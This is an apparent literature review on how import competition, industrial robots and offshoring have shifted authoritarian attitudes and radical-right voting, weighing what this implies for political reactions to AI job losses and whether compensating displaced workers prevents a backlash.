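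Adjusting for these county averages removes little of the influence of earlier attitudes, because the averages measure those attitudes poorly. A national survey interviews few people in any one county, so the averages are noisy, and they barely predicted the 2017 answers once the model included the other factors. The 2017 answers matched county averages from after 2001 much more closely than those from before. The researchers take this as a sign that attitudes shifted, but surveys taken closer together should match better anyway.

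To check whether migration explained the result, they repeated the analysis with the 472 white respondents who had not moved in 20 years. Authoritarian values were still higher in hard-hit diverse areas, although the extra effect of diversity was significant only at the 10% level when they used the instrument. Authoritarian people moving in therefore can't explain the result, but less authoritarian people moving out could, because that would raise the authoritarian share of those who stayed without changing anyone's mind. The best evidence against this explanation is earlier research showing that fairly few Americans left the places that Chinese imports hit.

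The survey was also taken in September 2017, when Donald Trump was president, so his voters had a new reason to agree that the country's leaders know best. People who had moved toward Trump for other reasons could therefore have scored higher on submission. This can't fully explain the results, because aggression and conventionalism also rose with import competition in diverse areas, and in the instrumental-variable estimates the extra effect of diversity was weakest for submission. But supporters often adopt the views of politicians they already like, so part of the link between values and votes may come from people's votes shaping their values.

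### Western Europe: stronger leaders, but not stricter parents

Evidence from several dates is better for detecting change. *The Economic Determinants of the “Cultural Backlash”* (Colantone and Stanig, 2018) uses surveys taken in fifteen Western European countries between the late 1980s and 2008. As in their study of votes, Colantone and Stanig measured import shocks over two years and compared regions within the same country. They also adjusted for each region's attitudes in the earliest available survey. The table shows which attitudes changed.

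| Attitude | Where the import shock was larger |
|---|---|
| Support for a strong leader free from parliament and elections | Higher |
| Support for democracy | Lower |
| Importance of liberal values, such as equality and freedom | Lower |
| Belief that immigrants undermine the country's culture | Higher |
| Belief that immigrants harm the economy | No clear difference |
| Preference for obedient, well-mannered children over independent, imaginative ones | No difference |
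| Support for harsher criminal punishment | No difference |
| Views on abortion and the importance of tradition | No difference |

Import shocks had a real but modest effect on political attitudes. In the instrumental-variable estimate, an import shock one standard deviation larger (340 euros per worker) moved support for a strong leader by about a tenth of a point on a four-point scale, equivalent to one person in ten moving one step. Without the instrument, the shift was about a quarter as large.

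Import shocks had no detectable effect on answers to the child-rearing questions, which measure how much people value obedience without mentioning politics. If the shocks had changed people's personalities, those answers should have changed too. Colantone and Stanig see the reaction as political, with economic distress turning people against the existing system, but they warn against reading too much into the null results.

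The result on criminal punishment also fits the American model badly, because that model predicts that economic decline increases the desire to punish. The European estimates did not separate diverse regions from others, so they could have missed a reaction confined to diverse places. In the American survey, however, attitudes to the use of force did change. Both studies found that import shocks affect more than votes, but they differ on how deep the change goes. The European evidence is stronger on this point because it covers many more people at several dates. It suggests that import shocks made some people more willing to accept a leader without checks, but changed their everyday values about order and obedience little.

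People's readiness to tolerate the removal of checks on a leader matters more to who ends up controlling AI than their views on raising children. They can tolerate it without becoming more authoritarian in private life.

Colantone and Stanig also found that import shocks reduced support for democracy mainly among people without a university degree. The estimated effect among graduates was less than a third as large as among the least educated, and was not statistically distinguishable from zero. But graduates' worries about the cultural effects of immigration rose at least as much as other people's. So the European results give less reason to expect graduates who lose out to AI to turn against democracy, and some reason to expect them to become hostile toward immigrants.

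### Does threat create authoritarian values or bring out existing ones?

The two studies touch on an older dispute in political psychology. In the 1940s and 1950s, writers such as Erich Fromm and Seymour Martin Lipset thought that economic insecurity could make people authoritarian. Many later researchers treated authoritarianism as a stable disposition that has visible effects only under certain conditions.

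Stenner (2012), in *Kindred Spirits, Common Spark*, calls these conditions "normative threat", meaning a threat to unity and shared values, such as a loss of faith in established authorities. When it rises, people with an authoritarian disposition, around a third of people by Stenner's estimate, express more racial, political and moral intolerance. On this activation view, a shock makes existing authoritarians act on their disposition rather than creating new ones, and the gap between them and everyone else widens.

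In *Authoritarianism, Threat, and Americans' Support for the War on Terror*, Hetherington and Suhay (2011) found that less authoritarian people became more hawkish and less supportive of civil liberties when they felt threatened by terrorism. Highly authoritarian people did not change because they already held those views, so the gap between the two groups narrowed. The findings come from two national surveys taken after the September 11 attacks.

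Hadarics (2025), in *Social Equality Is Rather Threatening Than Normative to Authoritarians*, notes that some researchers treat authoritarianism as a set of learned attitudes and others as a predisposition. The American import study cannot settle this dispute because the 18 statements measure attitudes, such as views on whether force is necessary. If a shock raises those scores, it may have created new authoritarians or brought out an existing disposition. The lack of an effect on Europeans' answers about child-rearing favors a stable disposition, at least for shocks that last only a few years.

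The model allows for both. People's taste for order stays fixed, while their desire to punish changes with wages. Surprisingly, people who care less about conformity increase the punishment they want by more. This is because the taste for conformity is in the formula's denominator, so people who care less need more extra conformity to feel better. In this respect the model agrees with Hetherington and Suhay, although the researchers did not test whether less authoritarian people reacted more.

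Different kinds of threat may also affect different people. *The authoritarian dynamic and Brexit* (Stevens and Banducci, 2022) found that seeing immigration as an economic or cultural threat had a stronger effect on support for Brexit among people with weak authoritarian dispositions, while normative threat had a stronger effect among people with strong ones. *Authoritarianism, perceptions of security threats, and the COVID-19 pandemic* (Stevens, Banducci and Horvath, 2023) compared surveys taken in England in 2012 and 2020. Authoritarian people's sense of threat rose more than other people's only on issues connected with out-groups. It did not rise for infectious disease, even during the pandemic.

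These findings affect how far a political reaction to lost jobs could spread. If a shock only activates an existing authoritarian disposition, the reaction is limited to about a third of the population, and it may be weak when the losses come from a technology that people don't associate with an out-group. If economic threat moves the less authoritarian majority, many more people could come to accept a strong leader, but their support might fade more easily once the threat has passed because they have no lasting preference for order.

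## Have industrial robots had the same effect as imports?

Industrial robots moved votes in much the same direction as imports did. In Western Europe and the United States, the regions and people most exposed to robots shifted toward radical-right parties or Donald Trump, usually by a few percentage points at most. The main difference is that import competition could shrink a whole industrial district, while robots often help some residents and hurt others in the same area.

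### Measuring one person's exposure

After their import studies, Colantone and Stanig studied robots with Massimo Anelli. Their 2021 paper, *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, covers voting in 13 Western European countries between 1999 and 2015.

The simplest measure of someone's exposure to robots, how easily a machine could do their current job, can be misleading because robots may already have changed which job they have. Someone who lost work at a car plant and now cleans a restaurant would look safe, because cleaning is hard to automate. Someone who is still unemployed has no job to assess, and a young person whom the plant didn't hire because of robots would look unaffected.

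The researchers therefore estimated which jobs each person would probably have had before robots spread. Their measure combines three things:

- the chance that someone of that age, sex, education and region would have worked in each occupation before the wave of automation
- how easily machines can do each occupation
- how fast the country was adding robots at the time

exposure of a person = growth in the country's robots × the sum, over all occupations, of (chance of working in the occupation × how easily machines can do it)

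*We Were the Robots* (2019), the working paper that preceded the article, estimated the chances from labor force surveys of the early 1990s and measured robot growth over the two years before each election. It used robot adoption in other European countries as an instrument.

Suppose there are only two occupations, machine operator and care worker. On a scale of how easily machines can do the work, operators score 0.9 and care workers 0.2. A man who left school early has a 60% chance of being an operator, so his score is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. A woman in the same region with a degree has a 10% chance, so her score is 0.27. If the country's stock of robots grows by 10%, their exposures are 10% of their scores, or 0.062 and 0.027. By the working paper's main estimate, that gap makes him about 2 percentage points more likely than her to vote for the radical right. If the stock grows by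 20%, the difference doubles.

### The effect on radical-right voting

A 2021 article by three Bocconi University researchers reports that a person at the 75th percentile of exposure to industrial robots was 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right than a person at the 25th. That is a large difference, since these parties averaged about 5% support in the sample. The difference was larger where exposure was more unequal. The gap between the most and least exposed people was a little over 3 points in Lombardy in 2006 and up to 6.5 points in northern France in 2002.

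The result held when the researchers adjusted for nativism, status threat, cultural traditionalism and globalization. But everyone in a country faces the same robot growth before a given election, so the individual measure of exposure differs among its voters only because of their age, sex, education and region. Men with little schooling vote for the radical right for many reasons, and the working paper's main model does not adjust separately for sex or schooling. Some of the apparent effect of robots could therefore come from other differences between these men and the rest of the voters.

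The researchers tried to rule this out by comparing people in the same occupational class who had similar values and similar views on gay rights. The estimate fell by about a quarter but remained clear. When they replaced experts' ratings of how easily machines can do each job with workers' own views from a 1997 survey, the estimate also fell, from 2.8 points per standard deviation of exposure to 1.3.

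A separate regional analysis of 14 countries avoids the problem by measuring exposure from each region's old mix of industries instead of personal traits. In regions one standard deviation more exposed to robots, the radical right's vote share was 1.8 percentage points higher, against an average of 5.7%. Without the instrumental variable, the estimate was about 0.8 points. The researchers expected this lower estimate because firms buy more robots in good times, when voters may be more content with mainstream parties.

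A one-standard-deviation increase in individual exposure to robots raised the vote for right-wing parties that favor trade protection by about 2.3 points. It lowered the vote for the pro-trade left and the free-market right by about 1.4 points each, and had no clear effect on the protectionist left. This is surprising because, in other surveys that Anelli and colleagues cite, workers in easily automated jobs want more redistribution. As with imports, voters may no longer believe promises of compensation. In PsyPost's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*, Stanig also points to the decline of labor unions, which used to connect factory workers to left-wing parties. The team was still collecting data to test this.

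### Winners and losers in the same town

A firm that installs robots may need fewer welders and more technicians. Suppose a region has equal numbers of welders who lose from robots and technicians who gain. If the welders become 4 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right and the technicians 4 points less likely, the region's total radical-right vote does not change. A study of regional averages would find no effect, even though both groups had reacted.

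Anelli and colleagues found that regional averages hid much of the economic distress and political dissatisfaction that were clear among individuals, but still showed gains for the radical right.

Colantone sees some reason for optimism because competition from Chinese goods led to the decline of whole industrial districts, whereas firms that buy robots tend to be successful, and their profits could in principle help pay for redistribution. The effect of robots on jobs varies by country. In research that the working paper reviews, each additional robot in an American commuting zone reduced local employment by about six workers. In Germany, new service jobs made up for the factory jobs that robots eliminated, but factories had fewer openings for people entering the labor market.

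The German pattern resembles the early evidence on AI. The individual measure can detect a political reaction to slower hiring because it counts people who would once have had the job as well as those who lost it.

The working paper also tested ten measures of people's circumstances and attitudes, and all ten worsened with exposure. More exposed people were less likely to have a permanent contract. They were more likely to think their pay unfair, their household income too low and unemployment within a year probable. They were more anxious and less satisfied with life, the national economy, the government and the way democracy worked in their country. They also had a lower sense of political efficacy, the belief that one can understand and influence politics.

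People who are dissatisfied with the way democracy works may want more of it, for example because parliament ignores people like them. The ten measures did not include support for a strong leader unconstrained by parliament and elections, which did rise with import shocks in Europe. The robot research is therefore weaker evidence that people turned to authoritarianism rather than just against the parties in power.

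### Which threatened workers turn to the radical right?

Im and co-authors (2019), whom Anelli and colleagues cite, used European surveys from eleven countries to study how secure workers threatened by automation felt. They scored each occupation's risk of automation from 0 to 1. As the risk rose from 0 to 0.6, the likelihood of voting for the radical right rose by about 4 points, and the likelihood of voting for the main center-right party fell by 16.

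The rise was strongest among people who said they were "coping" on their income, and nearly as strong among those living comfortably. There was no rise among people who found it difficult to get by. Those in the most difficulty became much less likely to vote for the main left-wing party as their risk rose, and they were the most likely not to vote. Im and co-authors conclude that fear of falling into hardship leads people to vote for the radical right, while being in hardship leads them not to vote.

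The surveys interviewed each person only once and recorded their current occupation, so people whom robots had already displaced may be counted in the wrong group. Still, the pattern supports the idea that fear of AI could change votes before many jobs are lost. It also suggests that severe job losses could produce fewer radical votes than expected, because the worst-hit people would stop voting.

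### Did robots elect Donald Trump?

Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political machinery*, studied the 2016 American presidential election. They asked whether Trump improved more on Mitt Romney's 2012 result in counties where robots per worker had grown faster between 2011 and 2015, given the local mix of industries.

The Republican share of the two-party vote rose 1.3 points more in a county at the 75th percentile of robot exposure than in one at the 25th. Adjusting for population, industry and trade, and comparing only counties in the same state, reduced the difference to about 0.4 points. With the researchers' preferred instrumental variable, it was about 0.9 points.

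That instrument replaces each area's industry mix in 2011 with its mix in 1980. It still uses American robot purchases, so the estimate could still reflect other changes in the industries that bought robots. A second instrument, based on robots in ten European countries, deals with that problem better. But in the full model it predicts American exposure too weakly to be useful, and its estimate is about five times as large and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

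Frey and colleagues then calculated who would have won if robot exposure had grown more slowly.

| Growth in robot exposure | States switching to Clinton | Electoral votes for Trump | Electoral votes for Clinton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | None | 306 | 232 |
| 10% lower | Michigan | 290 | 248 |
| 75% lower | Michigan, Wisconsin | 280 | 258 |
| 95% lower | Michigan, Wisconsin, Pennsylvania | 260 | 278 |

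In this calculation, Clinton needs Pennsylvania to win, and she carries it by 0.01% of the vote, fewer than 1,000 votes. With a slightly smaller estimate, Trump would still have won. Autor and colleagues reached a similar result for the same three states by halving the China shock. Both calculations could be right, because in an election this close many modest causes could each have changed the winner.

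The comparison covers only two elections, and a Democrat was president during both. Part of the swing to Trump may therefore have been a vote against the party in power, which some import studies also found.

### Why robot and import effects are hard to separate

Milner (2021), in *Voting for Populism in Europe*, compared the two shocks in the same data, from regions of 15 Western European countries between 1990 and 2018. Each figure is the increase in the populist right's vote share that goes with a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure:

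- imports from China: 1.1 points
- industrial robots: 0.7 points
- routine work, which is easier to automate: about 0.85 points

So robots mattered somewhat less than imports, but the difference is small. Milner's instrument covers only imports, so the robot figure is closer to a simple correlation.

Robots and imports both affect manufacturing regions, so an effect attributed to one could be due to the other. The tests suggest that this does not fully explain the results. Carmakers use the most robots, and the places most exposed to robots overlap only partly with those most exposed to Chinese goods. When Frey and colleagues adjusted for Chinese imports, offshoring and routine jobs, the estimated effect of robots did not fall. When Anelli and colleagues adjusted for Chinese imports, the estimated effect of robots stayed the same, while the effect of imports was small and not statistically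 significant. Their data run to 2015 and include the collapse in trade during the financial crisis. When they used only the years before the crisis, both effects were significant.

Even a perfect adjustment would leave a problem, because imports can cause automation. Milner cites research finding that the surge in Chinese imports pushed firms to adopt new technology. Suppose foreign competition eliminates 500 jobs in a town, and the surviving firms buy robots to cut costs, eliminating 200 more. A model that includes both shocks will attribute those 200 jobs to robots, although the firms would not have bought the robots without the imports. A model that includes only imports will attribute all 700 to trade. Both can be right, because the first separates the direct effects of imports and robots, while the second measures the total effect of imports, including the automation they cause.

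A region's exposure to both robots and imports also depends on how much manufacturing it had to begin with, so the effects of other changes in factory regions, such as weaker unions, can look like effects of either one.

There is fairly good European evidence that technology had an effect of its own, which matters more for a forecast about AI than how much of the change each shock caused. So a backlash can happen without a foreign competitor, although some of the voters who reacted to robots may have blamed one.

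### People who gain from new technology

Most research on this subject looks at workers who lose out. Gallego, Kurer and Schöll, in *Neither Left Behind nor Superstar*, studied everyone in work, following about 61,000 British workers between 1997 and 2017. They measured digitalization as the value of computers, software, databases and communications equipment per employee in each industry. They compared each person at different times while that person stayed in the same industry, so fixed traits such as personality or family background cannot explain the results.

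When this equipment increased by £1,000 per worker, graduates' net pay rose by about £0.40 an hour, or £768 a year. Workers with no qualifications lost about £0.16 an hour, and their chance of being unemployed at the next interview rose by 0.24 percentage points. About 61% of the sample had enough education to gain, though some of them also faced a slightly higher risk of unemployment. About 20% were in the groups that lost.

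The workers who gained from digitalization moved toward the political mainstream, and they outnumbered those who lost. For the same £1,000, graduates became about 0.6 percentage points more likely to support the Conservative Party and 0.64 points more likely to vote. They also became more likely to support whichever party was in government. Less educated workers moved away from the Conservatives, and there was some evidence that unskilled workers moved toward right-wing populists.

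These results may make digitalization look more benign than it was, because the study leaves out people who had left the labor force and unemployed people who reported no industry. These groups may include the workers technology hurt most. The results also come from one country, where the voting system makes it hard for small parties to win seats.

The British workers who gained from office software may not be a good guide to the effects of AI, even though office software is closer to AI than robots in car plants are. They were mainly graduates, who may benefit less from AI than they did from software. AI could enlarge the group that supports the status quo if it raises the pay of most educated workers, or shrink that group if it replaces them.

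Experiments give another reason to doubt that automation always causes a backlash. The political scientist Baobao Zhang told American workers how automation affects jobs and then asked about their policy preferences. The information convinced them that automation threatens jobs but barely changed their views on welfare, trade or immigration.

These experiments do not contradict the voting studies, because reading about a threat in a survey is much milder than losing a job to it. They do suggest that awareness of automation is not enough to change people's politics. Awareness is not necessary either, because, as Gallego and colleagues note, technology can change how people vote by affecting their pay and job security, even if they never connect those changes to technology.

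## Does it matter what people blame for the lost jobs?

If workers hurt by robots did not know robots were the cause, their votes may have depended on what they blamed instead. In experiments, Americans rate harsh leaders more highly when jobs go abroad, but mostly do not when the same number of jobs go to machines.

### The same layoffs with three different causes

Baccini, Ciobanu and Pelc (2025), in *The source of economic shocks matters for their political outcomes*, surveyed 3,505 American adults between December 2021 and January 2022. They asked each person to imagine that a local company was laying off 1,000 employees. The researchers randomly varied the reason, telling people that the company was moving production abroad (offshoring), replacing workers with new technology, or going bankrupt. Bankruptcy served as the comparison because people tend to see it as an ordinary business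 event.

Respondents rated, from 0 to 10, how far they agreed that political leaders should prevent layoffs of that kind. They also rated how good different types of politician would be at preventing them. The researchers treated two types as populist: a political outsider, and a politician who listens to the people. They treated three as authoritarian:

- one who "does not feel constrained by the rules to serve people's needs"
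- one who understands that "using force is sometimes required to bring about positive change"
- one who does whatever it takes to help local constituents, "even if it upsets other people in the country"

The table shows how much higher the average ratings were than in the bankruptcy group.

| Rating (0 to 10) | New technology | Offshoring |
|---|---|---|
| Political leaders should prevent these layoffs | +0.85 | +1.42 |
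| Populist traits | +0.06 (not significant) | +0.07 (not significant) |
| Authoritarian traits | +0.06 (not significant) | +0.23 |

Baccini and colleagues describe the first row as a rise of 9 percentage points for automation and 14 for offshoring. These are shifts along the rating scale, not increases in the share of people who wanted politicians to act. Still, people did not treat automation as something politicians could do nothing about.

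Only offshoring raised support for authoritarian traits, from an average of about 5.0 to 5.2, or roughly 5%. The difference between offshoring and automation is statistically significant (p = .03). Given the margin of error, automation's effect could be anywhere from about −0.1 to +0.2, so it could have a small effect that the survey did not detect. Support for populist traits may have had little room to rise, since it already averaged 6.3 in the bankruptcy group.

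The offshoring result is also weaker evidence that people want authoritarian rule than it first appears. Respondents judged which politician would be best at preventing layoffs, and someone can think a rule-breaker would be effective without wanting to vote for one. The third trait is not distinctly authoritarian, since many ordinary legislators fight for their own district at the expense of others. The traits about force and divisiveness produced most of the effect. The trait about ignoring rules contributed less, though it matters most for whether a ruler would face any checks on the use of AI.

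The study has other limits as evidence about AI. It ended about eleven months before ChatGPT's release, when "new technology" probably made people think of factory robots or self-service tills. The layoffs were imaginary, so people may have reacted more mildly than they would to real ones. The study covered only the United States. According to McGill University's *Only some kinds of job losses cause voters to elect strong leaders* (2026), the team plans to study Europeans, Canadians and job losses from AI.

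Two experiments that mention AI by name suggest that people still object less to losing jobs to technology than to offshoring. Magistro, Borwein and colleagues, in *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, showed 6,000 Americans and Canadians scenarios in which offshoring or generative AI changed jobs and prices by varying amounts. Respondents, especially Democrats, preferred AI to offshoring. Borwein, Bonikowski and colleagues (2024), in *Who Can Assert Ownership Over Automation?*, found that people in ten countries were less keen to protect workers from technology, including AI, than from offshoring or changes in what consumers buy. Neither experiment measured support for authoritarian leaders.

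### Why offshoring might favor harsh leaders

Baccini and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the difference, none of which they tested in the published article.

One possible reason is that governments can support people who lose their jobs, but find it much harder to stop a private company from moving a factory. Voters may conclude that only a leader willing to make threats could do it. Donald Trump threatened the furnace maker Carrier with consequences for moving production out of the United States, and a French minister threatened to nationalize a steel plant. But it is also hard to stop a company from buying machines, so this reason alone does not explain why automation had no effect.

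Another possible explanation is that offshoring benefits an identifiable out-group, foreign workers, while automation does not. People who feel that their group's status is threatened could then want a leader who will fight for their group, even if their own jobs are safe.

The last explanation is a wish to regain control, since people who feel powerless may be drawn to strong leaders who promise order. Technology can make people feel powerless too, so it fits the results only if competition from other people feels more threatening than competition from machines.

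Only the out-group explanation has been tested directly, in an earlier working paper on the same survey, Baccini, Ciobanu and Pelc's *Why Different Economic Shocks Have Different Political Effects*. The researchers asked respondents to guess how many of the 1,000 laid-off workers were not white. Offshoring raised support for the three harsher traits most among people who thought the victims were mainly white. For every additional 250 non-white workers a person guessed, the effect of offshoring fell by about 0.25 points, which is as large as its average effect. Guesses about the victims' sex, education or industry made no clear difference to support for those traits.

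In the automation group, guesses about race had no significant influence. The estimated effect was in the same direction as for offshoring and a little over a third of the size, but both estimates are so imprecise that the difference between them could be chance. White respondents thought that fewer of the victims were non-white than other respondents did, and this gap was almost as wide for automation (50 workers in 1,000) as for offshoring (56). If offshoring were special because it makes white Americans see themselves as the victims, its gap should have been clearly wider. The published article also found that white and non-white respondents reacted to the layoffs in much the same way.

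The working paper also used American election surveys from 1996 to 2016. White people whose jobs companies could easily move abroad became more distrustful of government as layoffs in their county rose. White people in routine jobs, which are easier to automate, became slightly less distrustful. The researchers did not know why the companies had laid people off, and distrust of government is not the same as support for a strongman. The out-group explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin.

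### When people respond to machines with tariffs

People may also want to punish foreigners for jobs that machines took. *Labour Market Shocks and the Demand for Trade Protection* (Di Tella and Rodrik, 2020) reports a 2018 online experiment in which 5,685 Americans read a news story about a garment factory that was about to close, with 900 jobs at risk. The story gave one of several causes for the closure, while a comparison group read about the factory without any job losses. Respondents then chose whether the federal government should do nothing, give the workers financial help, or restrict clothing imports.

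| Cause in the news story | Chose import restrictions |
|---|---|
| No job losses | 9% |
| Bad management | 10% |
| New technology | 14% |
| Falling demand for the product | 15% |
| Production moving to France | 23% |
| Production moving to Cambodia | 29% |

The stories about France and Cambodia differed only in the name of the country, but the results differed by six points. This supports the idea that it matters who benefits, although some respondents may have assumed that Cambodian factories mistreat their workers.

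Layoffs caused by technology raised support for import restrictions by five points, even though imports were not to blame. Some of this increase may be because respondents could not choose to restrict the technology, so import restrictions were the only option for those who wanted to save the factory.

*Restrict foreigners, not robots* (Wu 2023) found a similar pattern in a survey experiment. Reading about technology displacing workers made Republicans more likely to want tighter limits on immigration and Democrats more likely to want higher tariffs. Both remained reluctant to restrict technology, which most Americans like, according to a decade of national surveys. Wu argues that people welcome technological change but want to protect workers from it, so they penalize groups they already dislike.

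Baobao Zhang's three experiments seem to contradict this. According to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019), people in all three kept their views on trade and immigration even after seeing evidence that automation was the greater threat to jobs. The results may conflict because Wu looked at the parties separately. If only Republicans change their minds about immigration and only Democrats about tariffs, the average change on each question will be small. Both sets of results suggest that correct information about automation does not make people less hostile to foreigners.

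This doesn't necessarily mean that voters are confused. Chaudoin and Mangini (2021), in *Why Populists Neglect Automation*, argue that many voters are economic nationalists, who want their country to depend less on others. Tariffs appeal to them because they save jobs and reduce dependence on imports. Limiting the use of machines made at home also saves jobs, but it weakens an industry they are proud of. They therefore agree on limiting imports but not on limiting automation, so a politician who wants their votes will talk about imports. By April 2020, Trump had mentioned automation, robots or technology in 29 tweets and trade or tariffs in at least 528.

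Chaudoin and Mangini showed respondents a news story about layoffs at an American car plant, varying whether workers or machines replaced the staff and whether the replacements were American or foreign. Respondents leaned more toward financial support when American machines replaced the workers, and more toward restrictions when the machines were foreign. They also leaned more toward financial support when the jobs moved to another American state instead of abroad. So in this experiment, responses depended on whether the competition was foreign as well as whether it was a machine.

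### Why robots could still raise radical-right votes

Baccini and colleagues found that automation did not increase demand for authoritarian leaders, but that people exposed to robots voted more for the radical right. There are at least two ways to reconcile these results.

The first is misplaced blame. In the experiment, everyone in the automation group knew technology had caused the layoffs. In a real factory town, robots may replace workers gradually as people retire, while politicians and news reports talk about imports and immigrants. Frey and colleagues thought displaced workers were unlikely to have recognized the true cause of their troubles.

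Suppose robots eliminate 1,000 jobs, and 400 of the displaced workers blame foreigners while 600 blame machines. If the 400 become 10 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right and the others do not change, the party gains 40 votes. A regional study would correctly conclude that robots caused the gain. An experiment that told all 1,000 workers about the robots might find no effect, because none of them would still blame foreigners.

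The other explanation is that people may move to the radical right for its immigration policy, without wanting an authoritarian leader. The Republicans in Wu's study knew that technology was the threat and still wanted less immigration. Both explanations can be true, and under either one, the vote shifts caused by robots are weak evidence that automation makes people want authoritarian rule.

Automation may also lead some people to give up on politics. In *Structural Shocks and Political Participation in the US*, Chugunova, Keller and Samila (2023) found that turnout in American federal elections from 2000 to 2016 fell in counties more exposed to robots but not in those more exposed to imports, although the two shocks reduced incomes by similar amounts. In their survey experiment, people's beliefs about whether the government could help explained the difference. People who think the government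 can't help with automation have less reason to vote for any candidate, including an authoritarian one.

### Whom could people blame for AI job losses?

The reaction to AI may therefore depend on whether people see it as a machine, a foreign competitor or a tool of the rich. Those views have not settled. According to PsyPost's *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, a survey of about 6,000 Americans and Canadians found that respondents were divided over AI's economic effects, and politicians could exploit that division.

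**A foreign rival.** People could blame an out-group for AI job losses if they thought that another country was using AI to take their jobs. Chaudoin and Mangini predicted that competition from foreign technology, for example from China, would make economic nationalists want limits on automation, including automation made at home. Many of the leading AI companies are based in the United States, where voters may see them as a national asset, but they are foreign to voters elsewhere. AI could also make offshoring easier by reducing the skills that a task requires. If a company replaces ten office workers in Ohio with four in another country who use AI, many people in Ohio will probably blame the other country.

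Blaming a foreign culprit for lost jobs might raise support for whoever is in power, at least at first. In *How voters respond to economic shocks from abroad*, Ciobanu and van Spanje (2025) used a survey that was under way in six European countries when the American bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, comparing about 12,800 people interviewed before and after the collapse. Satisfaction with the national economy fell by about half a point on a scale from 0 to 10, but satisfaction with the government rose by 0.14 to 0.25 points. The rise was stronger among people who had not voted for the governing parties, and opposition parties did not become more critical in the four parliaments the researchers examined. In the United States, where the crisis began, voters did not rally behind the government.

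Such a rally could link job losses to authoritarian control, because a leader already in office can use it to weaken the limits on their power. But the European rally was small, and the study followed it for only about two months. People became happier with their governments, while their satisfaction with democracy did not change. Lehman's collapse was also sudden, and everyone heard about it at once, whereas AI may eliminate jobs gradually.

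People could instead blame the companies that build AI, the employers that use it, or the owners of either. This already has some appeal. In a 2026 poll of 2,511 working-class Americans, reported by The New Republic, respondents favored a tax on large corporations that replace workers with AI. Rich owners, like foreign workers, are identifiable people who benefit from the job losses, but anger at the rich need not lead people toward the same politicians as anger at foreigners. In Di Tella and Rodrik's experiment, bad management was the only cause of job losses that clearly increased support for financial help to workers, and it barely changed support for import restrictions. The researchers suggest that respondents didn't want to reward the managers, since tariffs help employers as well as employees.

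If people do want a leader who will confront AI companies, that leader could gain more power than one who confronts manufacturers. A president who bullies a furnace maker into keeping a plant open gains little lasting power, but one who forces an AI company to obey could gain a say over how it uses its most capable systems. A legislature could respond to the same layoffs with taxes or licensing laws, so the danger depends on whether voters think ordinary laws would work.

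**Technology itself.** If people blame AI itself, the experiments suggest that they will want politicians to act, but not necessarily a more authoritarian politician. This could change if AI comes to seem beyond anyone's control, a feeling that might attract people to strong leaders. The survey by Baccini and colleagues described technology replacing 1,000 workers at one company, which is far less alarming than AI replacing people across many occupations at once.

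So far, the clearest sign of AI's effect on jobs is that companies hire fewer young people for work exposed to AI. Applicants usually don't learn why they were turned down, so they may blame immigrants, tariffs or the government, and politicians can offer them an explanation. Borwein and colleagues tested this by showing people excerpts from candidates' speeches that promised to protect workers. Some excerpts contained only the promise, some added populist attacks, and some added both populist and ethno-nationalist language. Workers who felt vulnerable to technology responded well to all three. A candidate who blames foreigners for AI job losses could therefore win their support, but so could one who only promises to protect their jobs.

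## Would paying the displaced prevent a backlash?

Governments could try to prevent a backlash by paying people who lose work to AI. Many workers exposed to imports or robots have moved to radical-right parties, which often do not support larger benefits. Standard economic models predict instead that people who lose income will want more redistribution and vote for left-wing parties that promise it. If lost income alone caused the move to the radical right, compensation should prevent it, but the evidence on whether it does is mixed.

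### Do generous benefits keep voters away from populists?

Gingrich (2019), in *Did State Responses to Automation Matter for Voters?*, pooled 20 waves of the International Social Survey Programme from countries that had responded to automation differently, through early retirement benefits, larger public services or labor market rules. Workers exposed to technological change were more likely than others to vote for the mainstream left, as the economic models predict, but also more likely to vote for right-wing populists. Differences in compensation had little effect on how they voted. Where spending and labor market rules did matter, affected workers voted more for both the left and right-wing populists.

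Even if populists do better where benefits are generous, the benefits may not be the cause. Governments may spend more where workers are already in trouble, and many generous welfare states have voting systems that make it easier for small parties to win seats.

Comparing whole elections gives a more favorable picture. Foster and Frieden's *Compensation, Austerity, and Populism* studied 17 Western European countries from 1990 to 2017. An earlier draft, covering 187 elections, found that populist parties did worse in countries that spent more on social support, especially on income for people who were unemployed or had retired early. Benefits may reassure voters who fear needing them one day, even if they do little to change the votes of the workers most exposed to automation.

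The clearest sign that compensation matters comes from Britain, where the government began cutting welfare benefits in 2010. Fetzer (2019), in *Did Austerity Cause Brexit?*, combined results from all British elections since 2000 with surveys that followed the same people over time. Individuals and areas more exposed to the cuts became more supportive of the UK Independence Party (UKIP), which campaigned to leave the European Union. They were also more dissatisfied with politics and more likely to support Leave. Fetzer estimates that Remain could have won the 2016 referendum without the cuts.

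Britain's income gap between more and less skilled workers had been growing for years before the austerity cuts. *Did Neoliberalism and Austerity Cause Brexit?* (Economic Sociology and Political Economy, 2018), which summarizes Fetzer's working paper, reports that benefits offset this growth until 2010 and then largely stopped doing so. Fetzer concludes that open trade and the welfare state depend on each other, because voters will keep accepting trade only if the government helps those who lose from it.

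A weakness in the British evidence is that the places that lost the most benefits may already have been moving toward the far right, and would have continued to do so without the cuts. A reader who began as a skeptic raised this possibility in a Columbia University statistics blog post, also titled *Did Austerity Cause Brexit?* (2019), but still found Fetzer's argument fairly convincing.

Gingrich and Fetzer can both be right. People may take an existing benefit for granted, so a generous system earns the government few votes, but those who lose a benefit become poorer and can see who is responsible. The two studies also look at different people. Many workers exposed to automation still have jobs and claim nothing. Suppose generous benefits make each claimant 20 percentage points less likely to vote for a populist party. If 5% of exposed workers claim benefits, the populist vote in that group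 falls by 1 point, which a survey could easily miss. In a town where 30% of people depend on benefits, abolishing them would raise the populist vote by 6 points.

### Losing status without losing a job

Gingrich has another explanation for why benefits made so little difference. According to a summary by the Institute for the Future of Work, Gingrich argues that automation lowers both workers' income and their status, and that losing income moves them to the left while losing status moves them to the populist right. Benefits can replace the lost income but do not restore the status.

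Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, draws on similar arguments by Noam Gidron and Peter Hall (2017) and by Thomas Kurer (2020), who argue that income and social status can change independently. Workers in a declining occupation can feel they are losing social status while still employed. This decline may then increase support for the populist right more than unemployment does.

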